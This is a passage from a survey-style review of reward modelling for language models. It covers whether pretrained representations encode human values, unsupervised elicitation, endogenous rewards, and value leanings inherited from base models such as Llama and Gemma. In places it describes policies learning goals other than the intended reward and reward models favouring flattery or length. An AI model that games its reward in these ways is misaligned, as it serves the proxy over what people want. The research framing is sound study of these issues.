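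These correlations come from very little data. Each average covers only three preference pairs, one for each quality, and the individual values range from −0.445 to +0.125. ArmoRM combines 19 separate scores with weights that depend on the prompt, but the analysis uses a simple average of the 19 directions, so its split is only approximate. Patching can also push the network into a state that no real text would produce, as Nadaf acknowledges. In Skywork, preferred and rejected responses typically differ by 6.4 points on helpfulness, so a swap that moves the score by 30 has probably done this. The experiment therefore doesn't reliably rank the components by importance, but it does give good reason not to interpret the exact shares as causal.

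## Do pretrained representations contain what people value?

A reward model can only reward properties that its hidden states encode. Developers who start from a pretrained language model assume that those states already encode what people care about in a response, and that training on preference pairs will make the reward depend on it. This assumption combines three claims. The first, decodability, is that a simple function of the hidden state, such as a weighted sum, can recover the properties people value. The second, selection, is that training on preference pairs puts weight on those properties and not on others that often occur with them. The third, robustness, is that the score still tracks value on responses unlike the training data, including ones that a policy has learned to write because they score well.

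Most of the evidence concerns decodability. If what people value is decodable, that solves the problem of the driver and the pedestrians, where the feature that mattered was missing from the list. But decodability only means that good weights exist, and training may not find them. A hidden state that encodes whether an answer is correct also encodes the answer's length and tone, and training can lower the preference loss by using any of these. Two sets of weights can therefore rank every training pair the same way and still give different scores to a new response that is wrong but sounds right.

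### Reading scores from frozen hidden states

If a small network can predict preferences from a frozen base model's hidden states, the information it uses must already be in those states. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemma-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter model. They computed its hidden states once, stored each as a list of 2,048 numbers, and trained reward models with fewer than 600,000 parameters on these lists. Training on 10,000 samples took 28 seconds on an ordinary CPU, while fine-tuning Gemma-2B itself took well over an hour on a GPU.

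The prompts came from two Anthropic data sets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Sun and colleagues varied the number of labeled pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to about 45%. On harmlessness, the small models consistently matched reward models made by fine-tuning a whole language model. On helpfulness, they fell behind a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which improved more when labels were added or made more accurate. Apparently, a small network can extract most of what matters for harmlessness from the hidden state without fine-tuning the language model, but some of what matters for helpfulness becomes accessible only after fine-tuning.

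However, an existing reward model, rather than people, labeled these pairs, with artificial noise added to its choices. The experiment therefore shows that one language model's hidden states contain most of what this reward model scores, which is weaker than showing that they contain what people value.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a simpler readout on models that take images as well as text. They froze Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, and fitted only a weighted sum, with 2,048 weights for the smallest model. To make training pairs, they took captions from the web and changed a fact in each one. For example, if the original describes a red fence, the rejected version might make it blue. Their only human labels came from a benchmark they used to help choose which layer to read.

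With the 32-billion-parameter model, this weighted sum judged 72.4% of pairs correctly on VL-RewardBench, a test of preferences about images. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had scored 65.8%. The best layer was always four to twelve layers below the last, and in the four-billion-parameter model it beat the last layer by 5.8 points. Most reward models take h from the last layer, so a frozen head there can underestimate what the network represents. A weighted sum can also miss things the network can work out. On another benchmark, the same 32-billion-parameter model scored 4.7 points higher when it wrote out a judgment than when the weighted sum scored its hidden states. The models were instruction-tuned, so some of the useful features may come from that training rather than from pretraining.

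The same experiments show that knowing what can be decoded from a representation is little help in predicting which reward a head will learn. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two heads on the same frozen features but with different edited captions. One head was trained on the edits that most changed the score of CLIP, an older model that measures how well a caption fits an image, and the other on the edits that changed it least. The two heads looked almost the same on the benchmark used for development, scoring 59.7% and 60.3%, but they differed on VL-RewardBench. One judged hallucinations correctly 72.0% of the time and the other 78.4%, while on reasoning the first did better, with 63.4% against 56.8%.

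In another test, the comparisons led to a reward that was plainly wrong. A head learned to prefer human captions to a model's captions for the same images, but the two sets also differed in length and style. The head scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. When choosing among a policy's captions, it picked ones with more hallucinated objects. Other heads had worked well with the same frozen features, so the features were adequate.

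Some evidence suggests that hidden states are a better place to look for values than the model's output probabilities. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two kinds of reward model on the same preference pairs. One had a linear head on the hidden state, and the other computed its reward from the probability of the response, as Direct Preference Optimization does. When they paraphrased or translated the test responses, the linear head usually stayed more accurate. Their explanation is that texts with similar meanings have similar hidden states, so a training step that raises one response's score also raises the scores of its paraphrases. With probabilities, the same step may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it. On new subjects, which were mathematics and code, the probability-based rewards did as well or better.

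None of this shows directly that a fine-tuned reward model gets its features from pretraining. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Logan Riggs suggests that most of a preference model's features "are already learned in pretraining", but calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. The study applied sparse autoencoders to six layers of a reward model with about seven billion parameters. These networks rewrite a hidden state as a few active and often interpretable features. The study did not examine the base model in the same way, so it could not distinguish features learned in pretraining from those learned in fine-tuning. Many of the features with a large effect on the reward score were superficial, such as those for web addresses, thanks, and admissions that the user was right.

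Two later studies offer indirect support. *SteerRM* (2026) analyses reward models with sparse autoencoders trained only on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an approach that assumes fine-tuning leaves many of the base model's features in place. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), a reward model built on sparse features learned in advance scored 73.6, but 68.4 when a random layer of the same size replaced them.

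### Rewards with few or no human labels

If pretraining has already produced the relevant concepts, a reward model should need very few labels to find them. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiment with cheerful stories fits this prediction. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) used no human labels at all.

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, makes a pretrained model label its own training data. It begins with a handful of random labels, typically eight, and then adds or revises one label at a time, trying to increase this score:

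score = α × Σ log P(label | example, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. Two labels contradict each other if, for example, one ranks A above B and the other ranks B above A. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can end with the same label on every example, making the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The constant α balances the two terms. The search keeps any change that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, but less often as it goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

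| Task | Accuracy after training on reference labels | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

Each reference label for helpfulness was one crowdworker's judgment, and the labels for the other tasks were the benchmarks' own answers. On blog authorship, human judges scored only 60%, so the model was using information that its supervisors could not have taught it. Although the pretrained networks contained the relevant information, asking the models directly often gave results no better than chance on the first three tasks, even with an optimized prompt.

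Wen and colleagues also generated labels for 5,000 pairs of responses and used them to train a reward model based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. An assistant trained against this reward model scored about as well on average as one trained against a reward model that had learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants, so the comparison measures agreement with an existing reward model rather than quality itself.

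The process also depended on people, who told the model which concept to look for by describing one output as more helpful, harmless and honest than the other. To show that this matters, Wen and colleagues invented a preference that no description revealed, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. It can find a concept that pretraining has made prominent under a given description, but not what a particular person wants.

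*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows mathematically that the most coherent set of behaviours is the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model. Searching for coherence therefore favours whatever that model makes easy to describe. This may be truth or helpfulness, but the result doesn't guarantee either.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built data sets in which something else was more prominent than correctness. They paired right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems and marked one of each pair at random, by having a character in the prompt agree with it, adding punctuation or changing its tense. Unsupervised elicitation methods performed worse on these data sets, especially when the marks were most prominent. In another test, the methods had to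 classify political statements by either accuracy or political leaning, depending on the prompt. Most classified by political leaning whichever one the prompt asked for.

The comparison used a method that needs less compute in place of Internal Coherence Maximization. This method repeatedly feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had tested such simple alternatives against Internal Coherence Maximization, and Canavan and colleagues report that this one produced labels of similar accuracy. Training on easy labeled examples in the hope that the result would carry over to hard ones also failed on these data sets, and combining several methods helped only in part. Prominent features are easy to decode even when they are irrelevant to the question.

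Poor human labels raise a related problem, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new data, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They then measured how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and the same strong model trained on correct labels. On standard language tasks, it often closed a large part of the gap. On reward modelling, with the comparison data behind ChatGPT, it typically closed only about a tenth and almost never more than a fifth.

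This is hard to reconcile with the idea that preferences are already in the network and only need to be drawn out. One partial remedy did fit that idea. Training the strong model first on the text of the responses, without any labels, raised the recovered share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, perhaps because it made the relevant distinctions more prominent. The preference data may also have depended on conventions that pretraining would not be expected to teach, as with the poems about the sun. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

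### A reward derived from next-token prediction

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward function. They call this function the endogenous reward and argue that a formula can extract it without further training.

The argument goes back to inverse reinforcement learning. As in Sun's account of RLHF, a state s is the text so far and an action a is the next token. The language model gives each possible token a number f(s, a), called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

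π(a | s) = exp(f(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(f(s, a′)/α)

Next-token training adjusts the logits until these probabilities fit the text as well as possible. A version of IRL that uses only recorded demonstrations has the same objective, except that f is the total future reward of choosing a token and then continuing well. The trained logits therefore also solve the IRL problem, with the training text as the demonstrations. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had already written this kind of IRL as next-token prediction with an additional term that links successive tokens.

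To get the reward for a single token, Li, Xu and colleagues take its total future reward and subtract the value of the state that follows:

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′), where V(s) = α log Σ exp(f(s, a)/α)

Here s′ is the text with the new token added. The first formula gives f(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s), so the reward equals α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′). When these rewards are added up over a whole response, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

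r(response) = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The endogenous reward is therefore higher for the response to which the language model assigns the higher probability.

The proofs treat the writers of the training text as an expert who acts nearly optimally for the true reward, apart from some randomness. That assumption may be reasonable for carefully chosen answers. For text from the web, it would mean that people write good things more often than bad ones, in proportion to how good they are.

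For example, suppose that 70% of the texts answering a certain question repeat a popular myth and 30% give the correct answer, each in a single token. A perfectly trained model reproduces these shares. With α = 1, the myth's reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 0.70 chance of being preferred. The derivation is correct, since it recovers the reward for which the writers' behaviour was optimal. Length also affects the reward, because each additional token lowers a response's probability. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a response of 20 tokens has a log-probability of −13.9 and one of 40 tokens has −27.7, regardless of content.

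Li, Xu and colleagues also prove that the preferences implied by the endogenous reward differ from the expert's by at most αHε/2, where H is the response length in tokens and ε is the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token in any context. Two sets of preferences can differ by at most 1, so for a 500-token response with α = 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004. A model is unlikely to be that accurate about every rare token.

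The method still did well in tests. On RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs covering chat, mathematics, code and safety, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2% accuracy. The best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 70.1%, and three other methods that needed no training scored between 44.2% and 64.6%. The advantage came from chat, where it scored 84.7%. It scored 56.7% on mathematics and 49.4% on the hardest pairs, which is about chance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, so these figures don't show what a model contains after pretraining alone.

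A second experiment put descriptions of different readers in the prompt. On preferences from an academic setting, the endogenous reward matched the labels 76.9% of the time when the prompt described academic preferences, but only 30.4% when it described entertainment preferences. The model evidently represents several sets of preferences and can switch between them. This supports decodability, but someone still has to specify whose preferences the reward should follow.

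Li, Xu and colleagues then used the endogenous reward to train a mathematics model, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Because the reward is a log-probability, this training pushes the model towards the answers to which it already assigned the highest probability, which helps when those answers tend to be right. They warn that the method could amplify a model's existing biases in the same way. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, call the underlying fault "mimetic bias", meaning that the reward measures how likely a chain of reasoning is rather than whether it is sound. Their version samples several solutions and keeps those that pass a check at the end. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% higher than with ordinary endogenous rewards. The improvement is plausible, but the check adds information that likelihood does not provide.

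### Representing values and being directed at them

John Wentworth set out the theoretical argument for relying on pretrained concepts in *Alignment By Default* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. Wentworth suggested that human values might be a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learning systems would form because it summarises a great deal about the world. If so, a system trained only to predict its data would contain the concept before anyone tried to teach it. Imperfect feedback might then be enough to attach the system's goals to the concept, because using an existing concept is easier than building a new one. Wentworth also noted that this could fail, because feedback is only a proxy for values, and a system that models how people produce the feedback can predict it better than one that models the values themselves.

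In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth gave a reason why people's values might not be decodable from a model's representations. People care about things as they understand them in their own model of the world, including things they never observe, such as the happiness of a stranger on another continent. A machine that models the world differently may have no variable that corresponds to the one a person cares about. Some of the variables people care about may not correspond to anything in the real world either, as when somebody wants to please a ghost. It is then unclear what a probe for that person's values should find. The problem is less severe for language models, because they learn from text in which people use their own concepts, but this doesn't guarantee that they represent what people value on questions people have not written about.

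*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether human-like representations make values easier to learn. The researchers collected people's moral judgments of short descriptions of actions, along with ratings from people and several language models of how similar the actions were. Artificial agents then learned by trial and error which actions people approved of, using the similarity ratings to generalize from one action to another. Agents whose ratings were closer to human ones made fewer harmful choices while learning and judged unfamiliar actions better. The result also held for other aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. These findings support the view that human-like representations help, but the agents received people's value judgments directly as their reward, so the study does not test whether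 an agent would pick out values from a reward that only correlates with them.

The question became a public dispute because of GPT-4. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett revisited older warnings, chiefly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that writing down a function that captures human values would be extremely difficult. Barnett argued that GPT-4 had largely provided such a function, since it can judge a described outcome about as sensibly as most people. Barnett claimed that one part of the alignment problem, having a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, had turned out to be easier than the warnings implied, but not that alignment was solved.

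Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that this misread the warnings. MIRI had always expected an advanced system to understand what people value, because that understanding helps it predict them. The difficulty was making those values the system's goals, since a concept can be in a system's model of the world without influencing its goals. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had made the same point ten years earlier in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). Barnett answered that a function people can consult differs from private understanding inside a machine, because developers can use the function as a training target.

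RLHF is an attempt at what Barnett describes, and Yudkowsky's distinction applies to it at two points. A base model may represent what is good while the reward head gives weight to something else. Even if the reward model scores responses correctly, the policy trained against it may learn a different goal that happened to earn high scores during training. The decodability experiments support Barnett to the extent that they show a usable function can be read from the representations. They are not evidence about which goal a policy learns, and the two heads of Li, Fan and colleagues show that even the reward model's target can vary while the representation stays the same.

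### What is good, what people call good, and what a rater approves

"What people value" can mean at least three things, which a language model might represent separately. The first is what is actually good, such as a medical answer that is correct and will help the patient. The second is what people generally say is good, which the model can learn from many texts. The third is what a particular rater will approve, given that rater's instructions, knowledge and limited time.

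The experiments above measured different targets. The reference labels for mathematics in Wen and colleagues recorded whether a solution was correct. Their test labels for helpfulness were a majority vote of four people, so the 68.0% measures agreement with what people say. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with a reward model, which at best imitates a rater. High accuracy on one of these targets doesn't guarantee high accuracy on the others.

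Preference labels often don't distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether most people would call it correct, and whether the rater approves of it, because the three usually coincide. An answer that meets all three conditions supports all three explanations equally. Cases where they differ are more informative, but they tend to favour the wrong explanation.

| Pairs | Better answer | Answer most people would call better | Answer the rater chose |
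|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | True | True | True |
| 12, about a common misconception | True | False | False |
| 8, where the rater had no time to check | True | True | False |

A reward model that scores only what is good predicts 80% of the labels. One that scores what people would call good predicts 92%, and one that scores what the rater will approve predicts all of them. With the best scale for each model's scores, the average Bradley–Terry loss is 0.50 for the first, 0.28 for the second and close to zero for the third. Collecting more pairs of the same kind makes the third model's advantage clearer, because the rater produced the labels. Wentworth had noticed this weakness.

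A real reward model may not reach that point, because its data is limited and training first uses whatever is easiest to learn from. Under the reward head's update rule, a property that differs a lot between the two hidden states gains weight sooner than one that differs a little. If correctness is prominent in the hidden state and a rater's lack of time is barely represented, the head may learn correctness and treat the eight careless labels as noise. It is less likely to ignore the common misconception, which the base model learned well in pretraining. The outcome depends on which properties the base model makes prominent, and Canavan and colleagues found that political leaning can be more prominent than truth.

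Labels can distinguish what is good from what a rater approves of if they come from a source that doesn't make the rater's mistakes. Li, Fan and colleagues retrained their head on a policy's own outputs, using automatic checks to label which were right. For captions, the check tested whether the objects mentioned were in the image. When the new head picked the best of 16 captions, the rate of hallucinated objects was 5.1 points lower than in the policy's default captions, an improvement that none of the earlier heads had achieved. However, it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9% of the head trained on edited captions, so a developer who chose between them by that benchmark would have kept the one that was worse at avoiding hallucinated objects.

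## Preferences a reward model inherits from its base model

Two developers who train reward models on the same preference pairs with the same settings could get models that reward different things if one starts from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. Both base models may well represent everything the labelers care about, but pretraining could also influence how much each feature counts. If pretraining only supplies the features and the labels alone decide their weights, the two reward models should end up rewarding the same things.

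### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search, a direct way to look for such differences. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer.

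One paper compared two reward models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", with "wonder" and "hope" close behind. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. Both ranked words for some minority groups near the bottom, which the paper attributes to preference data in which those words appear mostly in rejected responses. Such data could explain this shared fault, but not why the models' top answers differ.

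Reward models also tended to score common English words higher than rare ones. On the "greatest thing" prompt, this held for eight of ten models, and for five after adjusting for how positive each word is. A word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer, but a model must learn it to predict text, so Christian and colleagues suspected that the preference came from pretraining.

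The statistical evidence for an effect of the base model was weaker. Reward models with the same base ranked tokens more similarly, but so did models with similar positions on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. When the analysis included both factors, the coefficient was 0.05 for base model and 0.69 for benchmark position. The two factors were hard to separate because three of the four Gemma-based models were the three highest-ranked in the sample.

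A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the difference more carefully. It used the same ten open-weight reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It used 54 prompts instead of a few, made by varying the wording of the question, with half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

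To measure values, the researchers took lists of agency and communion words from a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated for analysing text. Agency words concern a person's own goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". For each reward model and prompt, the researchers computed the median rank of the words in each group.

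On the prompt for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On the prompt for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A reward model that simply gave high scores to agency words would do so on both prompts, so this reversal would not occur. The differences were medium-sized, at a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

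These leanings are relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as answers to "best" and lower as answers to "worst", as one would expect if the rankings reflected a value. But they ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both questions, and Llama-based models did the same with words about authority. The latter differences may reflect the words themselves more than any judgment about what is good.

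Neither leaning is demonstrably wrong, since the question of whether love or freedom is the greatest thing has no correct answer, and people disagree about it too. The problem is that the difference comes from the base models. If the labelers have a settled view on the question, two reward models that rank the answers differently cannot both match it.

One-word answers are also an unusual test. Preference data rarely ask a labeler to choose between "love" and "freedom", so the labels do little to determine these scores, and the base model has more influence than it would over an ordinary response. In 2025 Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but those optimised strings are not ordinary responses either. The 2026 paper also did not train a policy against these reward models to see whether its answers to normal questions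 would change.

### The difference between two language models as a reward

The ten reward models came from several developers, who used different data and methods, so the comparison alone cannot show that the base model is responsible. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They ranked 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists by the probability that each language model assigned to them as the answer. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B differed in the same way as the reward models, including the reversal for "worst". The versions with only pretraining did too, so the difference existed before any instruction tuning or preference training.

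They also compared the language models by treating the difference between them as a reward function. The method relies on a result about RLHF. Developers usually train a policy to maximize its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started from. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, π(y) the policy's probability, r(y) the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. Training maximizes

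Σ π(y) · [r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(y) = λ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. Substituting that into the objective leaves

λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Ideal training thus multiplies the starting probability of each response by the exponential of its reward and rescales the result.

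The rearranged equation also works in the other direction. Given any two language models that assign some probability to every response, the reward that would turn the first into the second is

r(y) = λ log(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) + a constant for the prompt

Direct Preference Optimization uses the same identity. One can calculate the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama through RLHF, even though Llama was not trained that way. This reward is based on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so tendencies they share largely cancel. The endogenous reward comes from a single model and lacks this cancellation.

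In practice, the ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce. An example with invented probabilities shows why.

| Answer | First model | Second model | Log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A fragment of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | about 0 |

The code fragment has by far the largest log-ratio, although both models almost never give it as an answer. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities for that answer (last column). The weighted score is no longer the exact reward from the derivation, but it shows where the two models' answers differ noticeably.

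To check the score, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". When they compared the fine-tuned model with the original on new prompts, all ten words ranked in the top ten.

Another comparison, between the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing" prompt, scored 85,517 tokens by how much each gained in going from Gemma to Llama. "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second-lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one small model. However, all 21 comparisons used instruction-tuned models and the same prompt. The evidence that the difference goes back to pretraining is the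 ranking of 82 nouns by a single pair of small models, and it does not identify what in the pretraining caused the difference.

### Reward models trained on identical data

In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference pairs and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size). One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection. Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, which does not overlap with Skywork. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search on the "greatest thing" prompt.

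In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The ranks of agency and communion words stabilised about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining. Until then, the ranks moved as one would expect if the labels were correcting each model's initial leaning. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose and "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell, while in the Llama-based model, "families" and "marriages" rose and "decision" fell.

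The amount of data mattered more than its source. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, but this is not a general threshold. A reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's. Its gap did not narrow at all during the Skywork run, and after 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback it still differed from both others. All three base models date from 2024, and nobody has yet surveyed base models more widely.

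The training method may also have helped preserve the leanings. The runs used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. This limits how much the hidden states can change. Fine-tuning every weight might have removed more of the difference, or removed it with fewer pairs.

Some developers deliberately preserve the hidden states. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the problem that a new reward head has random weights. Early in training, the preference loss adjusts the base model's features to suit this arbitrary head, which can damage distinctions that would have been useful on unfamiliar text. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original next-token layer beside the reward head, and both layers read the same hidden states.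 Training minimizes

(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

where α sets the balance between the two. In the simplest version, the second loss just makes the preferred responses more probable, so the hidden states have to remain usable for writing text.

The method improved accuracy most on data unlike the training set. Yang and colleagues trained reward models from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 preference pairs. On new pairs from the same source, the method raised accuracy from 72.1% with ordinary training to 73.2%. On HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8%. Freezing the base model gave only 63.8% on the first test and 66.4% on the second, so the pretrained features did need adjusting, but only within limits.

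Preserving useful features may also preserve the base model's leanings. The two reward models that ranked "LOVE" and "freedom" first in 2025 were both GRMs. Christian and colleagues found a large gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based GRMs even after training on more than 630,000 pairs, several times as many as had reduced the gap in their own runs. They suggest that the GRMs' text-generation loss could be responsible. But the GRMs also differed from the models in those runs in training data and other details, so a proper test would train reward models with and without that loss on the same pairs.

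### Seeds, lineages and writing styles

Pretraining can affect rewards even when the model family and text corpus stay the same. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text each run saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, using a different fine-tuning seed each time.

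The 25 resulting reward models at each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 responses. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. The preference data therefore left many of these choices undetermined, and pretraining influenced them.

This made pretraining seeds useful for building ensembles, which average the scores of several reward models so that their individual errors partly cancel. On a summarisation task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% for one that varied the pretraining seed. Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that every member shared, which averaging cannot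 remove. If all Gemma models lean towards communion, an ensemble of Gemma-based reward models presumably will too.

Base models also have a lasting effect on policies. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models short scenes in which someone has to comment on a friend's cake or poem. They inferred from the chosen remarks how much weight each model put on being informative, being kind and appearing to have the right balance of the two, much as classic IRL infers weights on named features. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model with every combination of two preference data sets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and at the end the Qwen models still put more weight on being informative than the Llama models did.

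However, in the runs with a separate reward model, every policy trained against the same one, ArmoRM. The difference that remained after training must therefore come from the policies' own starting points, which is evidence that the effects of pretraining persist, but not that they persist through the reward. The direction of the difference also doesn't fit a simple idea of a model family's character. Qwen had the most communion-leaning reward model in the word test, yet the Qwen policies generally put less weight on kindness than the Llama ones. The two studies used different sizes of Qwen and measured different things, but a ranking of single words may be a poor guide to how a model treats people in conversation.

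Developers have practical reasons to choose one base model over another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares over 100 reward models on a harder successor to RewardBench. Of two eight-billion-parameter models from the same Skywork series, the one built on Llama scored 84.1 and the one built on Qwen scored 78.4. The paper also finds that RLHF can work much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages, and recommends matching them. A matched reward model may share the policy's leanings, which would make it less likely to correct them.

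A reward model that simply inherited its base model's preferences would probably give higher scores to text to which its base model assigns high probability. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this kind of sensitivity to style, alongside biases such as length and agreement with the user. For each of 4,800 responses written by various language models, they calculated its length-adjusted probability under one language model and subtracted the median for nine others. The difference is high when the text is unusually typical of that one model. They then correlated this difference with the reward.

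The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4. All five reward models tended to score text typical of Qwen2.5-7B highest, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37, though none of them was built on that model. The reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B had a slightly negative correlation, −0.05, with the style of its own base model.

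This pattern is hard to explain by inheritance. The reward models may have learned it from preference data that contain many responses in a similar style. It may also reflect quality, because the test did not control for response quality, and text to which a capable model assigns high probability may be better. In four of the five reward models, the correlation with the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B was clearly negative or close to zero, and in the fifth it was −0.11, so even within one model family there was no common style that all the reward models rewarded.

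## How preference labels reward the wrong features and training amplifies them

A reward model can also learn the wrong features from the preference pairs, whatever its base model. Suppose raters want correct answers, and the correct answers in the data also tend to be longer. Length then predicts the labels, so a reward model can lower its loss by putting weight on length. Length here is a spurious feature, a property that predicts preference labels but does not itself make a response better. Training a policy against this reward then makes its answers longer, because the policy moves towards whatever raises its score.

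### One label, many possible reasons

A label records which response the rater chose but not why. The chosen response may have been more accurate, longer, better organised and friendlier. Training gives some of the credit to every feature on which the two responses differ. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that reward models for mathematics have trouble learning to recognise whether a solution is correct, so they come to rely on how detailed it is.

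We can tell which of two features led raters to prefer a response only from pairs in which neither response has more of both. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs, and one response in each pair is longer than the other.

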